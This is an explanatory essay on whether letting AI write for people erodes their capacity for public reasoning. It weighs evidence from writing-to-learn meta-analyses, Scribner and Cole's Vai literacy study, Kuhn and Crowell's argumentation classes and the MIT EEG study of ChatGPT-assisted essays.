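# Does Delegating Writing to AI Erode Citizens' Capacity for Public Reasoning?

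## What public reasoning requires and how delegation could weaken it

Public reasoning is the giving, weighing and revising of reasons about shared decisions, in terms that people who disagree can assess. It happens in parliaments and courts, and also in school essays, letters to the local paper, comments on planning proposals and arguments at residents' meetings. Much of it is written. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection can have a large language model, an AI system that produces fluent text on request, do that writing for them. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a survey of Canadian students from October 2025 in which 73% used generative AI for schoolwork and 45% admitted that their "first instinct" with an assignment was to use AI instead of writing the first draft themselves. If citizens delegate this writing to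 AI, they may also lose some of their ability to reason with one another.

Philosophers have mostly used a narrower idea, public reason. The American philosopher John Rawls held that citizens exercise political power properly only when they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably believe that other citizens might accept them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* entry, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid if everyone affected could accept it without coercion, and that people have to find such norms through open argument in which anyone may raise a relevant point.

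In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) applied the strict version of public reason only to judges, officials and candidates for office, and only on fundamental political questions. Ordinary citizens take part by asking themselves what laws they would enact if they were legislators. Essays and letters to the editor belong to what Rawls called the background culture, where the strict rules do not apply. The broader definition above still requires reasons that opponents can assess, but it covers any speaker and any topic.

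In Habermas's theory of language, a speaker who makes a claim implicitly guarantees that they could back it with good reasons if necessary, and the hearer is free to accept or reject the claim (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jürgen Habermas*). A citizen who signs a letter whose arguments came from a chatbot makes the same guarantee, but may not be able to give those reasons when asked.

Public reasoning draws on the ordinary skills of finding reasons, foreseeing objections, judging evidence, stating a position and revising it. Suppose a town council wants to close a street to cars, and a resident writes to oppose the plan. "I park there" will not persuade anybody who parks elsewhere, so the resident has to find a reason that matters to other people, such as deliveries or a neighbour who cannot walk far. They have to guess how cyclists and shopkeepers will respond, decide whether the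 traffic figures in the council's leaflet are reliable, and state their position clearly enough for a stranger to criticise it. As they write, they may notice that an objection is stronger than their reason and change their mind.

Some of these skills also matter for human oversight, which means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Someone who cannot see the gap in a neighbour's argument will probably miss the same gap in an argument from an AI system, though it is uncertain how far one skill carries over to the other.

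### The worry in four links

In *The Broader Picture*, a post on the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, Nathalie Smuha (2025) argues that schools teach writing in order to teach thinking, so the process matters far more than the finished text. Students who skip the process develop less skill, stay insecure about their writing, and turn to AI again, which makes the problem worse. Smuha concludes that this harms everyone, because democracy depends on people who can evaluate arguments and hold the powerful to account. Smuha adds that relying on AI is typically harmless where the process matters little, but that recognising those cases takes judgement, which comes from experience.

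That argument contains several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. "Delegation" here means letting AI produce the ideas or wording of a text, rather than correct text the writer wrote.

1. Writing exercises the skills of public reasoning.
2. Delegation removes that exercise.
3. The missing exercise lowers unaided performance (how well people do without AI), and the loss lasts.
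4. Weaker individual skill makes public debate, or human oversight of AI, worse.

The conclusion that delegation weakens public reasoning depends on all four premises, and each could be false. Writing might only record what people have already worked out in conversation, in which case delegating it does little harm. Theories of how writing produces thought predate chatbots and are still disputed. People might also delegate writing they would never have done themselves. A tenant who was never going to complain to the housing office loses no practice when a chatbot drafts the complaint. People might make up the lost practice elsewhere, in meetings or at the dinner table, or regain the skill quickly once they need it.

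The largest inference in the argument is from individual skill to the quality of public debate. A few people who argue well can expose a bad plan for everybody, so the quality of a town's debate does not track the average skill of its residents. Debate could even improve while individual skill declines. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on scaling up deliberation (organised discussion in which people exchange reasons before deciding or advising on a public question), points out that deliberation is conducted through language. Complex vocabulary and abstract argument keep many people out. Language models could lower that barrier but also introduce their own biases.

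In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for AI that helps large numbers of citizens deliberate, but they also warn that citizens who outsource forming their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker capacity for independent reasoning. They add that even if the final decision were good, a system that produced a consensus without anyone deliberating would skip the civic learning that, in their view, makes agreement valuable.

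### Offloading, and two ways to lack a skill

Psychologists call passing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define the term more broadly as using physical action to reduce a task's mental demands, such as tilting your head to read a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. They review what triggers offloading and how it affects later thinking, and link both to metacognition, people's judgements about their own minds. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the result as a trade-off in which offloading improves performance on the task at hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever the person offloaded. People often choose to offload because they misjudge their own ability. This fits Smuha's insecure students well, since a student who wrongly believes they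 cannot write will delegate an essay they could have managed.

How much delegation weakens reasoning depends on which tasks people delegate. Kelly and Burkell compare calculators with satellite navigation. A calculator takes over a small routine step in a larger problem and leaves the student free to think about the rest. A navigation system takes over nearly the whole task, and drivers who rely on it tend to know their surroundings less well. Generative AI resembles the calculator when it proofreads an essay and the navigation system when it writes one, except that the work it takes over in writing includes analysis, synthesis and evaluation, the skills schools most want to teach.

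Research on older tools gives some reason for calm. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which using technology was associated with a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. The calculator evidence deserves more weight here, because healthier people may simply use more technology, and dementia in old age is very different from losing the ability to answer an objection. One argument against applying either finding to language models is that calculators left the composing of thoughts to the human, whereas language models do the composing. Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support, which seems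 right.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses medicine's current terms for two ways a person can lack a skill. Deskilling means losing a capability one already had, and never-skilling means failing to develop it because a tool did the work during the years of learning. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which people absorb the tool's errors into their own later reasoning. A 50-year-old editor who has a chatbot write columns risks deskilling, while a 14-year-old pupil who has never built an argument alone risks never-skilling. The pupil's case is probably more serious, because the editor at least has a skill to relearn. Research on memory has found that people who once practised something past the point of mastery forget it more slowly and relearn it faster.

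Greengrass also distinguishes between handing over reasoning and handing over the checking of that reasoning. A doctor who lets software rank the possible diagnoses has handed over some reasoning, and one who also stops asking whether the ranking is any good has handed over the checking too. Overseeing AI consists of that checking, so losing it would matter even if the doctor's other skills stayed intact.

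### Why a good essay proves little

An essay that someone wrote with AI shows what the person and the tool can do together, but it is almost no evidence of what the person learned. The same would be true of any other aid. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of evidence, going back to experiments on rats, that performance during practice is an unreliable guide to learning. The review defines learning as lasting change that shows up later or in new situations.

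In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day. A second group got no food until day 11, and before then made as many errors as a third group that never got any. Once the food appeared, the second group's errors dropped almost at once to the level of the first group's. The rats had been learning the maze before they were fed there, though their behaviour hadn't shown it.

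Fatigue can hide learning in people too. Stelmach (1969) had one group practise climbing a ladder with little rest and another with plenty. The rested group climbed more rungs during training, but the tired group had caught up by a later test. The error that matters for AI is the reverse, where good performance during practice hides poor learning. Cramming an exercise into one session usually improves performance during training but leaves people worse at it later than spreading it out would. Soderstrom and Bjork report that people often judge how much they are learning by how well they perform in practice, and so come to prefer the worse method.

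Fluent paragraphs written with a chatbot are a similarly misleading sign of how much a student has learned. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) concludes from recent research on schools that outsourcing tasks to generative AI without pedagogical guidance raises performance but brings no real learning gains. It also finds that AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use. To find out what somebody has learned, a researcher has to test them without the tool, preferably after some time has passed.

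Researchers also need to compare groups that were similar before they used AI. Gerlich (2025), one of the studies that Enríquez and colleagues cite for their warning, found that heavier users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. The tools may have weakened their critical thinking, or people who find critical thinking hard may use the tools more. Kelly and Burkell describe a review of navigation systems that found both effects, with poor navigators using the devices more and getting worse as a result. Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who writes with AI, the two groups should start out alike on average in ability, confidence and everything else, so a later gap too large for chance is an effect of the AI.

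Researchers often report the size of such a gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If essay marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and the groups differ by 2 points, d is 0.2, which is conventionally called small. A 5-point difference gives a d of 0.5, or medium. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, about 58% of the better group scores above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

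### An illustration with numbers

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Skill next period = 0.9 × skill now + effort × learning rate

Each period, a person forgets a tenth of their skill and gains some back through practice. The gain is their effort multiplied by their learning rate, which is how much they learn per unit of effort. Skill settles where the loss equals the gain, at ten times effort times learning rate. With an effort of 1 and a learning rate of 10, that is 100.

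| Person | Effort | Learning rate | Skill at start | After 1 period | After 10 periods | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced writer, no AI | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Experienced writer, AI halves effort | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 95 | 67 | 50 |
| Same, and AI doubles the learning rate | 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Beginner, no AI | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 65 | 100 |
| Beginner, AI halves effort | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 33 | 50 |

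Evidence that AI cuts effort therefore does not prove that it reduces learning. The learning rate may rise at the same time, for instance because the writer sees a good example of what they are trying to write, and experiments with cover letters suggest that something like this can happen. But if effort falls to a fifth of its former level, the learning rate has to rise fivefold to make up for it, and if effort falls to zero, no increase in the learning rate is enough.

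The table also shows why short studies of experienced people could miss a real decline. Skill eventually falls by half, but in the first period it drops only from 100 to 95. If individuals' skill has a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.25.

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, builds an economic model on a similar equation. A person's unaided skill in the next period equals what remains of their current skill, plus what they learn from the share of work they do without AI, plus deliberate practice. Meng does not count AI used purely as a tutor, checker or source of feedback as substitution, so in this model substitution can only reduce learning from ordinary work. The pessimistic results therefore depend partly on this definition, and Meng has no data to test them. The model's more useful idea is that the loss stays hidden while the AI works well and becomes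 visible when the system fails or someone has to justify a result from first principles.

Meng also assumes, too strongly, that a person with no skill of their own gets nothing out of AI because they could neither instruct it nor judge its answers. Someone who could never have written a formal complaint can get a serviceable one from a chatbot in a minute, though telling whether it is good is harder.

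## Whether writing builds reasoning: school experiments and the Vai literacy study

Long before ChatGPT, teachers told pupils that writing is a way of thinking, and researchers tested parts of that idea in classrooms and, in one case, in Liberian villages. Their findings are relevant to the first of the four links, the premise that writing exercises the skills of public reasoning.

### Two accounts of how writing produces thought

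The saying that writing is thinking comes partly from a theory that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981, as Thomson (2026) notes in *the process of writing*. Flower and Hayes divided writing into planning (finding and organising ideas), translating (putting them into words) and reviewing (rereading and changing the text). Writers do these in no fixed order, planning in the middle of a sentence and revising before they have written a word.

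Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, describe this as a problem-solving theory, in which writers develop new thoughts by working out how to affect a reader. The resident from the previous section may come to see the street closure differently while looking for a reason that a cyclist would have to answer. Inexperienced writers often skip this step and write down what they remember about the topic, in the order they remember it. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia called this knowledge telling. Experts rework what they know to suit their purpose, which the two called knowledge transforming. So even on this theory, a lot of ordinary writing produces no new thought.

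David Galbraith thinks writers also discover some of their ideas while composing sentences. Flower and Hayes assumed that writers retrieve ideas already stored in memory, whereas Galbraith models memory on neural networks. A network can complete "a canary can..." with "fly" or "sing" although no single unit stores either fact. The knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units, and the network generates the answer anew each time. On this view, a writer's opinion of a topic is also implicit, and the writer finds out what it is by writing. Each sentence expresses part of the opinion. That part then becomes less active, and the writer next draws on what remains, which may contradict the previous sentence.

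The two accounts differ on what a writer can safely delegate. If Flower and Hayes are right, someone who plans carefully and reviews the result critically could leave the wording to a machine and still do most of the thinking. If Galbraith is right, that writer would miss some ideas that come only from working out the wording.

Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, tested the accounts against each other with 78 Dutch students. Each student spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether society's growing dependence on computers and the internet was a good thing. In the next five minutes, half made an outline and the other half summed up their opinion in one sentence. Everyone then wrote an article for the university newspaper in half an hour while software logged their keystrokes. Before and after writing, the students rated how much they knew about the topic on a seven-point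 scale.

Students who moved text around and restructured it as they wrote reported larger gains in understanding, as both accounts predict. Among students who had started from a single sentence, those who wrote in quick, short bursts and corrected themselves on the spot also reported larger gains, which only Galbraith's account predicts. Among students who had an outline, those who wrote this way reported smaller gains. The quick bursts associated with greater understanding were also associated with worse articles.

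This modestly supports Galbraith. The students judged their own understanding with one question, and the research on practice and learning described earlier gives reason to distrust such judgements. They also weren't assigned to write in bursts, so some may have written that way because their ideas were already developing. The experiment is stronger evidence against the assumption that a well-written text shows that its author has thought. Baaijen and Galbraith found no simple relationship between the two, even in articles that students wrote alone.

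### What pupils learn by writing about a subject

Schools have tried using writing to build pupils' understanding of a subject, an approach called writing-to-learn. A science teacher might have pupils spend ten minutes writing a paragraph explaining why ice floats instead of going over the material again.

Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement*, pooled 48 such programmes and found a small positive effect. The outcomes were conventional measures such as final grades and scores on exams, quizzes or tests, according to the data's documentation on Quantargo. Longer programmes worked better, as did those with metacognitive prompts, which ask pupils to reflect on what they have understood and what still confuses them. Programmes in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14) and those that set longer pieces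 of writing did worse. The result for longer pieces counts somewhat against the idea that more composing means more thinking.

*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments with pupils from grade 1 to grade 12. It excluded studies that did not test pupils beforehand, or that gave the writing group more teaching time or different content. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which would put roughly 62% of the pupils who wrote above the average of those who wrote less or not at all. The effect was about the same in all three subjects and at every age.

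Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a summary for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, breaks the results down by type of task, test and study. Some of the widest gaps are these, with the number of studies in brackets:

| Feature | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the writing task | Evaluating: 0.44 (17) | Knowing or comprehending: 0.16 (18) |
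| Kind of text | Argument: 0.42 (7) | Graphical representation: 0.19 (8) |
| Metacognitive prompts | Yes: 0.40 (30) | No: 0.15 (25) |
| What the test measured | Applying knowledge: 0.45 (17) | Knowledge: 0.24 (7) |
| Random assignment | No: 0.42 (25) | Yes: 0.21 (31) |

Graham and colleagues found that features of the task, the test or the study did not explain the differences between results, so the top two rows don't prove that pupils learn most when they evaluate and argue on paper. Only seven studies used argumentative writing, and the plausible range for their average (0.17 to 0.67) overlaps heavily with the range for plain informational writing (0.09 to 0.60). The result in the bottom row could also be due to chance, but random assignment is the better design, so 0.2 is probably a safer guess at the true effect than 0.3.

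A larger gap between these studies and the first link is that the tests measured learning in school subjects. Pupils who understand the water cycle better after writing about it may be able to use that knowledge in a later argument about a reservoir. But these figures do not show whether the pupils got better at finding reasons an opponent would accept, or at noticing when the opponent has a point.

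### Literacy and reasoning among the Vai

In anthropology, Goody and Watt (1963) made a much grander claim about writing and reasoning in *The Consequences of Literacy*. As the psychologist David Olson summarises it, they argued that alphabetic writing helped people to separate history from myth and to develop formal logic, and was a main cause of a society based on laws and rules. They rejected the old idea that people without writing have a "primitive mind", but thought that anthropologists had overreacted to it by denying that literacy makes any important difference.

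In *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Jack Goody argues that writing encouraged criticism, and through it scepticism and logic, because a written statement lasts and people can examine it more closely than speech. For example, citizens can compare a minister's speech with last year's manifesto. But the argument concerns whole societies over centuries, and a society might owe its logic to writing without each person who learns to write becoming more logical.

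Psychologists tested whether writing builds reasoning in individuals. In Senegal in the 1960s, Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to sort pictures and objects into groups and explain their choices. Children who went to school switched more readily between sorting by colour, shape and use than those who didn't, and explained themselves in fuller sentences. Greenfield took this as a sign of abstract thinking and suggested that written language promotes it. But the children who could write had also learned arithmetic, answered teachers' questions and sat tests at school, any of which might have made the difference.

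Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai, a people on the coast of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25% of Vai men could read and write it, and they had learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. Some Vai had also been to school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare literate and non-literate adults who had never been to school, and estimate the effect of schooling separately.

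They first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those that had led other psychologists to credit literacy with abstract thought. People with more schooling did better, but those who knew the Vai script and had not been to school did no better than people who could not read at all.

Scribner and Cole then tested the narrower idea that learning to write teaches people to think about language itself, for instance to define words or explain what is wrong with a sentence. Vai literates did slightly better on only a few of these tasks, such as explaining a grammatical error in spoken Vai. Performance on one task also barely predicted performance on another, so there was no sign of a single underlying skill.

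After a year of mostly negative results, Scribner and Cole changed their approach and looked at what the Vai used writing for. Literate people mostly wrote letters, between one and forty a month each. They also recorded who had given what at funerals, kept business accounts and, in a few cases, wrote diaries or family histories. Someone writing a letter has to tell an absent reader everything the reader needs to know. Scribner and Cole therefore taught people a simple two-player racing game, played on a board with coloured chips, and asked them to explain it without the board to somebody who had never seen it, and also to dictate a letter about it. Vai literates gave far more of the necessary information, both face to face and in the letter. They nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, much as a good Vai letter begins by stating its subject.

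Reading the Vai script had a similarly specific effect. The script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. When Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken up into syllables, advanced readers understood them best, but readers had no advantage when the sentences were broken up into words.

This is strong evidence against the idea that writing improves reasoning in general, though it has limits. Nobody assigned Vai men to learn the script, so those who learned it may have differed from the rest beforehand. Such differences would more easily explain the gains the study found than the absence of others. The greater limit is that the Vai hardly ever used writing to argue, so the study could not show the effects of writing arguments. Scribner and Cole expected broader effects where people use writing for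 many purposes. But they warned schools not to assume that practice in writing essays would produce logical reasoning. They said schools with that aim should choose teaching that served it, which might include talk.

One of the gains does matter for public reasoning. Vai letter-writers were better at explaining something to a stranger who could not ask questions, even when they were speaking, and the resident has to do the same in a letter to the council.

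### Argument practised on other people

In *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking* (2011), Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell report something close to the comparison that Scribner and Cole's warning calls for. Kuhn and Crowell followed pupils at a public middle school in the north-eastern United States for three years, from the age of 11 or 12. The school had divided its new pupils into three classes with similar test scores. The researchers picked two classes at random for their programme, with 48 pupils in the main analysis, and used the third, with 23 pupils, for comparison. All three classes had philosophy twice a week.

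The comparison class discussed social issues with a teacher and wrote about 14 essays a year. The other two classes wrote only four and spent most of their time arguing. They took one topic per quarter, such as whether parents should be allowed to teach their children at home. First they worked in groups with classmates who agreed with them, collecting reasons and guessing what the other side would say. Then, in pairs, they argued by online chat with six opposing pairs, one per session, and filled in sheets on how they could have answered better. Each quarter ended with a debate between the two sides, a review of which moves had worked, and an essay.

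Every year the pupils also wrote a test essay on a question they had not studied, whether experienced teachers should earn more than new ones. At the start, 35% of pupils in both groups made at least one argument against the opposing position. The rest only praised their own position or gave no real argument. After three years the figure was 79% in the dialogue classes and 29% in the comparison class, which had written more essays. Thirty per cent of the dialogue pupils also admitted a weakness in their own side or a strength in the other, which nobody in the comparison class did. In a second essay, on whether doctors should help incurably ill people to die, 73% of the dialogue pupils argued against the opposing view, compared with 29% of the comparison class and 24% of pupils the same age at a similar school.

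The dialogue pupils also became more interested in evidence. When Kuhn and Crowell asked pupils what they would like to know to help their argument about teachers' pay, the dialogue pupils listed about four questions each, while the comparison pupils averaged a third of a question. With the next year's intake, the essay result held up after two years (73% against 38%), but the difference in the number of questions was too small to rule out chance.

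Kuhn's explanation is that children know what conversation is for. "It has a point in real life," she says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Argue?*, whereas a school essay often has no reader who disagrees. But the classes also differed in other ways. The dialogue pupils had adult coaches, fact cards and a partner to plan with. The main study also had only three classes, so differences between teachers could account for some of the gap. Kuhn and Crowell acknowledge that they cannot say which elements mattered.

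The pupils typed their arguments, so this also doesn't show that talk works better than writing. They could scroll up and see exactly what the other pair had claimed, which is the advantage Goody saw in writing. They wrote a great deal, but to somebody who was about to answer.

*Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, argues that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge what others say. In their account, people reasoning alone mostly collect support for what they already believe, and they accept weak reasons because nobody objects. They judge other people's reasons much more strictly.

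One of their examples is a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong alone, while groups that talk it over usually get it right. The puzzle makes discussion look a little more effective than it is, because anyone who sees the answer can prove it to the others, which isn't possible in a dispute about a street closure.

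If Mercier and Sperber are right, people reason worst in the situation of someone writing alone, so we would expect the comparison class's essays to be one-sided. But the dialogue pupils also wrote their test essays alone, and they seem to have been able to imagine an opponent after arguing with enough real ones. The later section on deliberation covers whether an AI system could serve as the opponent.

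### Which writing matters: the dispute in 2026

The strongest recent statement of the first link is a newspaper column, *I'm Begging You* (Stephens, 2026), in which Bret Stephens urges readers of The New York Times never to write with AI, even for routine emails. He argues that writing compels thought in ways that silent reflection and speech rarely do, and that everyday writing exercises the same "intellectual muscle" as writing that matters. He concludes that people who stop doing everyday writing will reason less well and that democracy will suffer, because people who could read and write for themselves have historically been good at choosing and advocating for themselves. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) makes a similar case for schools, and neither piece presents new data.

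The older evidence does not support Stephens very well. Vai men who wrote dozens of letters a month did not reason better in general, as they should have if writing trained a single general reasoning ability. Writing memos may mostly make people better at writing memos. Kuhn and Crowell's pupils learned more about arguing from exchanges with classmates than from essays, which is hard to reconcile with the special status Stephens gives to solitary writing. The historical link between literacy and democracy has the same problem as Greenfield's study in Senegal, because literacy's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Countries that taught their citizens to read also built schools and acquired newspapers and political parties.

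In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) divides academic writing into seven tasks, including putting settled content into grammatical sentences, making a vague idea explicit, producing alternatives, criticising a draft and checking claims against sources. In his view, authors often lose little by delegating the wording of settled content, but they lose more by delegating the first attempt to put a problem into words.

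Fourie describes a historian with an archive and two possible explanations, one familiar and one unfamiliar that accounts for an awkward document. If the historian asks a language model for a draft before writing anything, it will probably return a clear version of the familiar explanation. The historian can still edit the draft, but is now comparing versions of an account they didn't write, and may never address the awkward document. This is close to what later sections call reactive writing. Fourie contrasts the historian with a researcher who has good data but needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one. A model can save most of that extra time without changing the evidence, as long as the researcher has already worked out what the evidence shows.

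The example is based on a model much like the equation in the previous section. In this model, an author's judgement fades without use, and four activities restore it: formulating ideas, revising, checking and getting feedback. A chatbot that supplies the whole answer can displace all four, but one that criticises the author's own draft may add to the feedback. Fourie therefore advises writing your own account first, however roughly, and using the chatbot afterwards.

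Kim and Mei (2026), in *Procedural Collapse*, make almost the same distinction between work that builds the writer's understanding and work that does not, such as fixing typos or formatting citations. They add that a writer who requests a complete essay hands over both kinds. The writer then has to check the argument, evidence and wording of a finished text at once, which is so demanding that even a conscientious person may skim. This is a prediction they have not yet tested.

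Fourie is frank about how little direct evidence there is. The writing-to-learn results support the general idea that composing helps people learn. So does a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered material better, by 0.40 standard deviations, when they had produced it themselves than when they had read it. Most of those studies used simple verbal material, however, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex. As for writing your own account first, Fourie points to an experiment on persuasive explanations of data in which thinking privately beforehand gave people little protection. (Fourie also used AI to help draft and revise the paper, and says so.)

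Galbraith's research raises a difficulty for Fourie's line. If ideas form while people compose sentences, formulating a problem and wording it are partly the same activity. Fourie concedes much of this in reply to the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who has argued that authors find the flaws in an argument by writing it out. The two positions may differ little in practice, but they imply that a few bullet points are a poor substitute for a rough draft. A resident who types five bullet points into a chatbot and sends the letter it produces has done some of the planning but skipped the drafting, during which they might have noticed that one point contradicts another.

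So the first link holds in a narrower form than Stephens gives it. Writing exercises public reasoning when people use it to work out a position and to answer somebody who disagrees. Much of the writing people now delegate does neither. The ordinary school essay may also contribute less than its defenders think, since the comparison class wrote about 14 a year for three years and got no better at dealing with the other side. Kuhn and Crowell had no class that wrote nothing, so the essays may have done some good that the study could not detect. Pupils who delegate them also give up the small gain in subject knowledge. But the greater loss to public reasoning probably comes when people delegate an argument with a real opponent, such as a letter to the council or a reply to a neighbour's petition. Most adults write few of these, so they lose little practice by delegating them.

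## The MIT brain-activity study of essay writers

In June 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which became the best-known study of people who delegate essays to a chatbot. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote. They concluded that the ChatGPT users were accumulating "cognitive debt", their term for later losses of engagement and memory caused by letting AI do the mental work. If they are right, delegation removes some of the exercise that writing provides (the second link) and leaves writers worse off once the tool is gone (the third link).

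The most detailed criticism comes from psychologists in Vienna and Dresden. In *Commentary on Kosmyna et al. (2025)*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the MIT team for starting such research and collecting a valuable dataset, but argue that the team should draw more cautious conclusions from several of its results.

### Three essays and an optional fourth

The team recruited 60 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. Participants had 20 minutes in each session to answer an essay question from the SAT, an American college entrance test, such as whether we should always think before we speak. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first used ChatGPT (OpenAI's GPT-4o) as its only source of information, the second could search Google but saw no AI-generated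 answers, and the third had no tools. Everyone wore a cap with 32 electrodes and gave an interview after each session. Fifty-four people, 18 per group, wrote three essays this way.

Eighteen participants came back for an optional fourth session. Nine from the ChatGPT group now wrote without tools, and nine from the no-tool group wrote with ChatGPT, all on topics they had written about before. Nobody from the search group took part.

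Over the study's four months, the ChatGPT group spent only one hour writing essays, in three 20-minute sessions. Between sessions, people in all three groups presumably used chatbots as much as they normally would. An hour is long enough to see how people behave with a tool, but it would be surprising if it changed how well they can think.

### What the electrodes recorded

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltage changes on the scalp, which arise when large numbers of brain cells are active together. The voltages rise and fall in rhythms, which researchers sort into bands by speed. The four bands in this study were, from slowest to fastest, delta, theta, alpha and beta. Kosmyna and colleagues studied connectivity, a statistical relationship between the signals at different electrodes. If activity at the back of the head helps to predict activity at the front a moment later, their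 method registers a connection from back to front. This doesn't prove that the back sent a signal to the front, because a deeper region that the electrodes pick up poorly could be driving both.

EEG shows when brain activity happens more precisely than where. According to the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, EEG cannot precisely locate activity in deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories. The researchers also did not separate the stages of writing, such as finding ideas and composing sentences. This makes the groups hard to compare, because someone using ChatGPT spends part of the 20 minutes typing requests, reading and copying. Their brain signals would probably differ from those of someone composing sentences even if both were thinking equally hard.

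The no-tool group had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, followed by the search group and then the ChatGPT group. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It may mean that someone is deeply engaged, or that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed.

*The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, an article by The BS Detector, examines a social media thread that reported this result as a "47% reduction" and reached about 17 million impressions. The figure matches the alpha band, for which Kosmyna and colleagues counted 79 significant connections in the no-tool group and 42 in the ChatGPT group. But as Stanković and colleagues explain, a "significant connection" here means one that was stronger in one group than in another. So 79 connections were stronger without tools and 42 were stronger with ChatGPT, but these counts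 don't measure how strong either group's connections were overall. In the beta band, the same kind of count was higher for the ChatGPT group than for the no-tool group.

Some of these differences may also be due to chance. The researchers appear to have run up to 1,000 analyses of variance (tests for differences between several averages) on pairs of electrodes. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 such tests would produce about 50 false positives if no real differences existed. Researchers normally correct for this by making the threshold stricter. Kosmyna and colleagues say they did so "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which tests this covered or how the team had selected the 1,000.

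The sample was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study like this needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The same formula gives about 100 for the more common target of 80%. With 54 participants, the chance is roughly 50%. Small studies miss real effects, and they also tend to exaggerate the ones they find, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance with so few people.

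Even so, the ChatGPT users plausibly did less mental work. Time reports that they put in less effort with each essay and by the end were often copying and pasting. This is better evidence for the second link than the EEG is, because a person who pastes in a paragraph has not composed it.

The set-up may have encouraged the copying. Participants received $100 for three sessions, and some complained that they had too little time. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, told Scientific American that students "would and should" use AI differently in the real world. His claim that they would is harder to defend than his claim that they should, given how many Canadian students said their first instinct with an assignment was to use AI.

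### Memory, ownership and marks

After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting anything from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This gap is far too wide to be due to the small sample.

The search group's result counts against the idea that using tools is harmful in general. Kosmyna and colleagues argue that mental activity falls as people rely more on outside help, and brain connectivity did follow that pattern. But people who searched the web could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools. They had looked up material but still wrote the sentences themselves. The memory loss therefore seems to come from delegating the wording, which fits the older finding that people remember best what they produced themselves.

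Quoting is a weak measure of understanding, however. People usually remember the gist of a text for longer than its wording. A resident who wrote to the council about a street closure will probably have to explain at a meeting why deliveries matter, and they might be able to defend their letter even if they have forgotten every sentence of it. People can also memorise a sentence without understanding the argument it belongs to.

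Stanković and colleagues add that ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to memorise, and that Kosmyna and colleagues do not explain in enough detail how they matched quotations to essays. The interviewers also asked participants about their arguments. The answers would have been a much better test of whether participants had thought about the question, but Kosmyna and colleagues did not report them.

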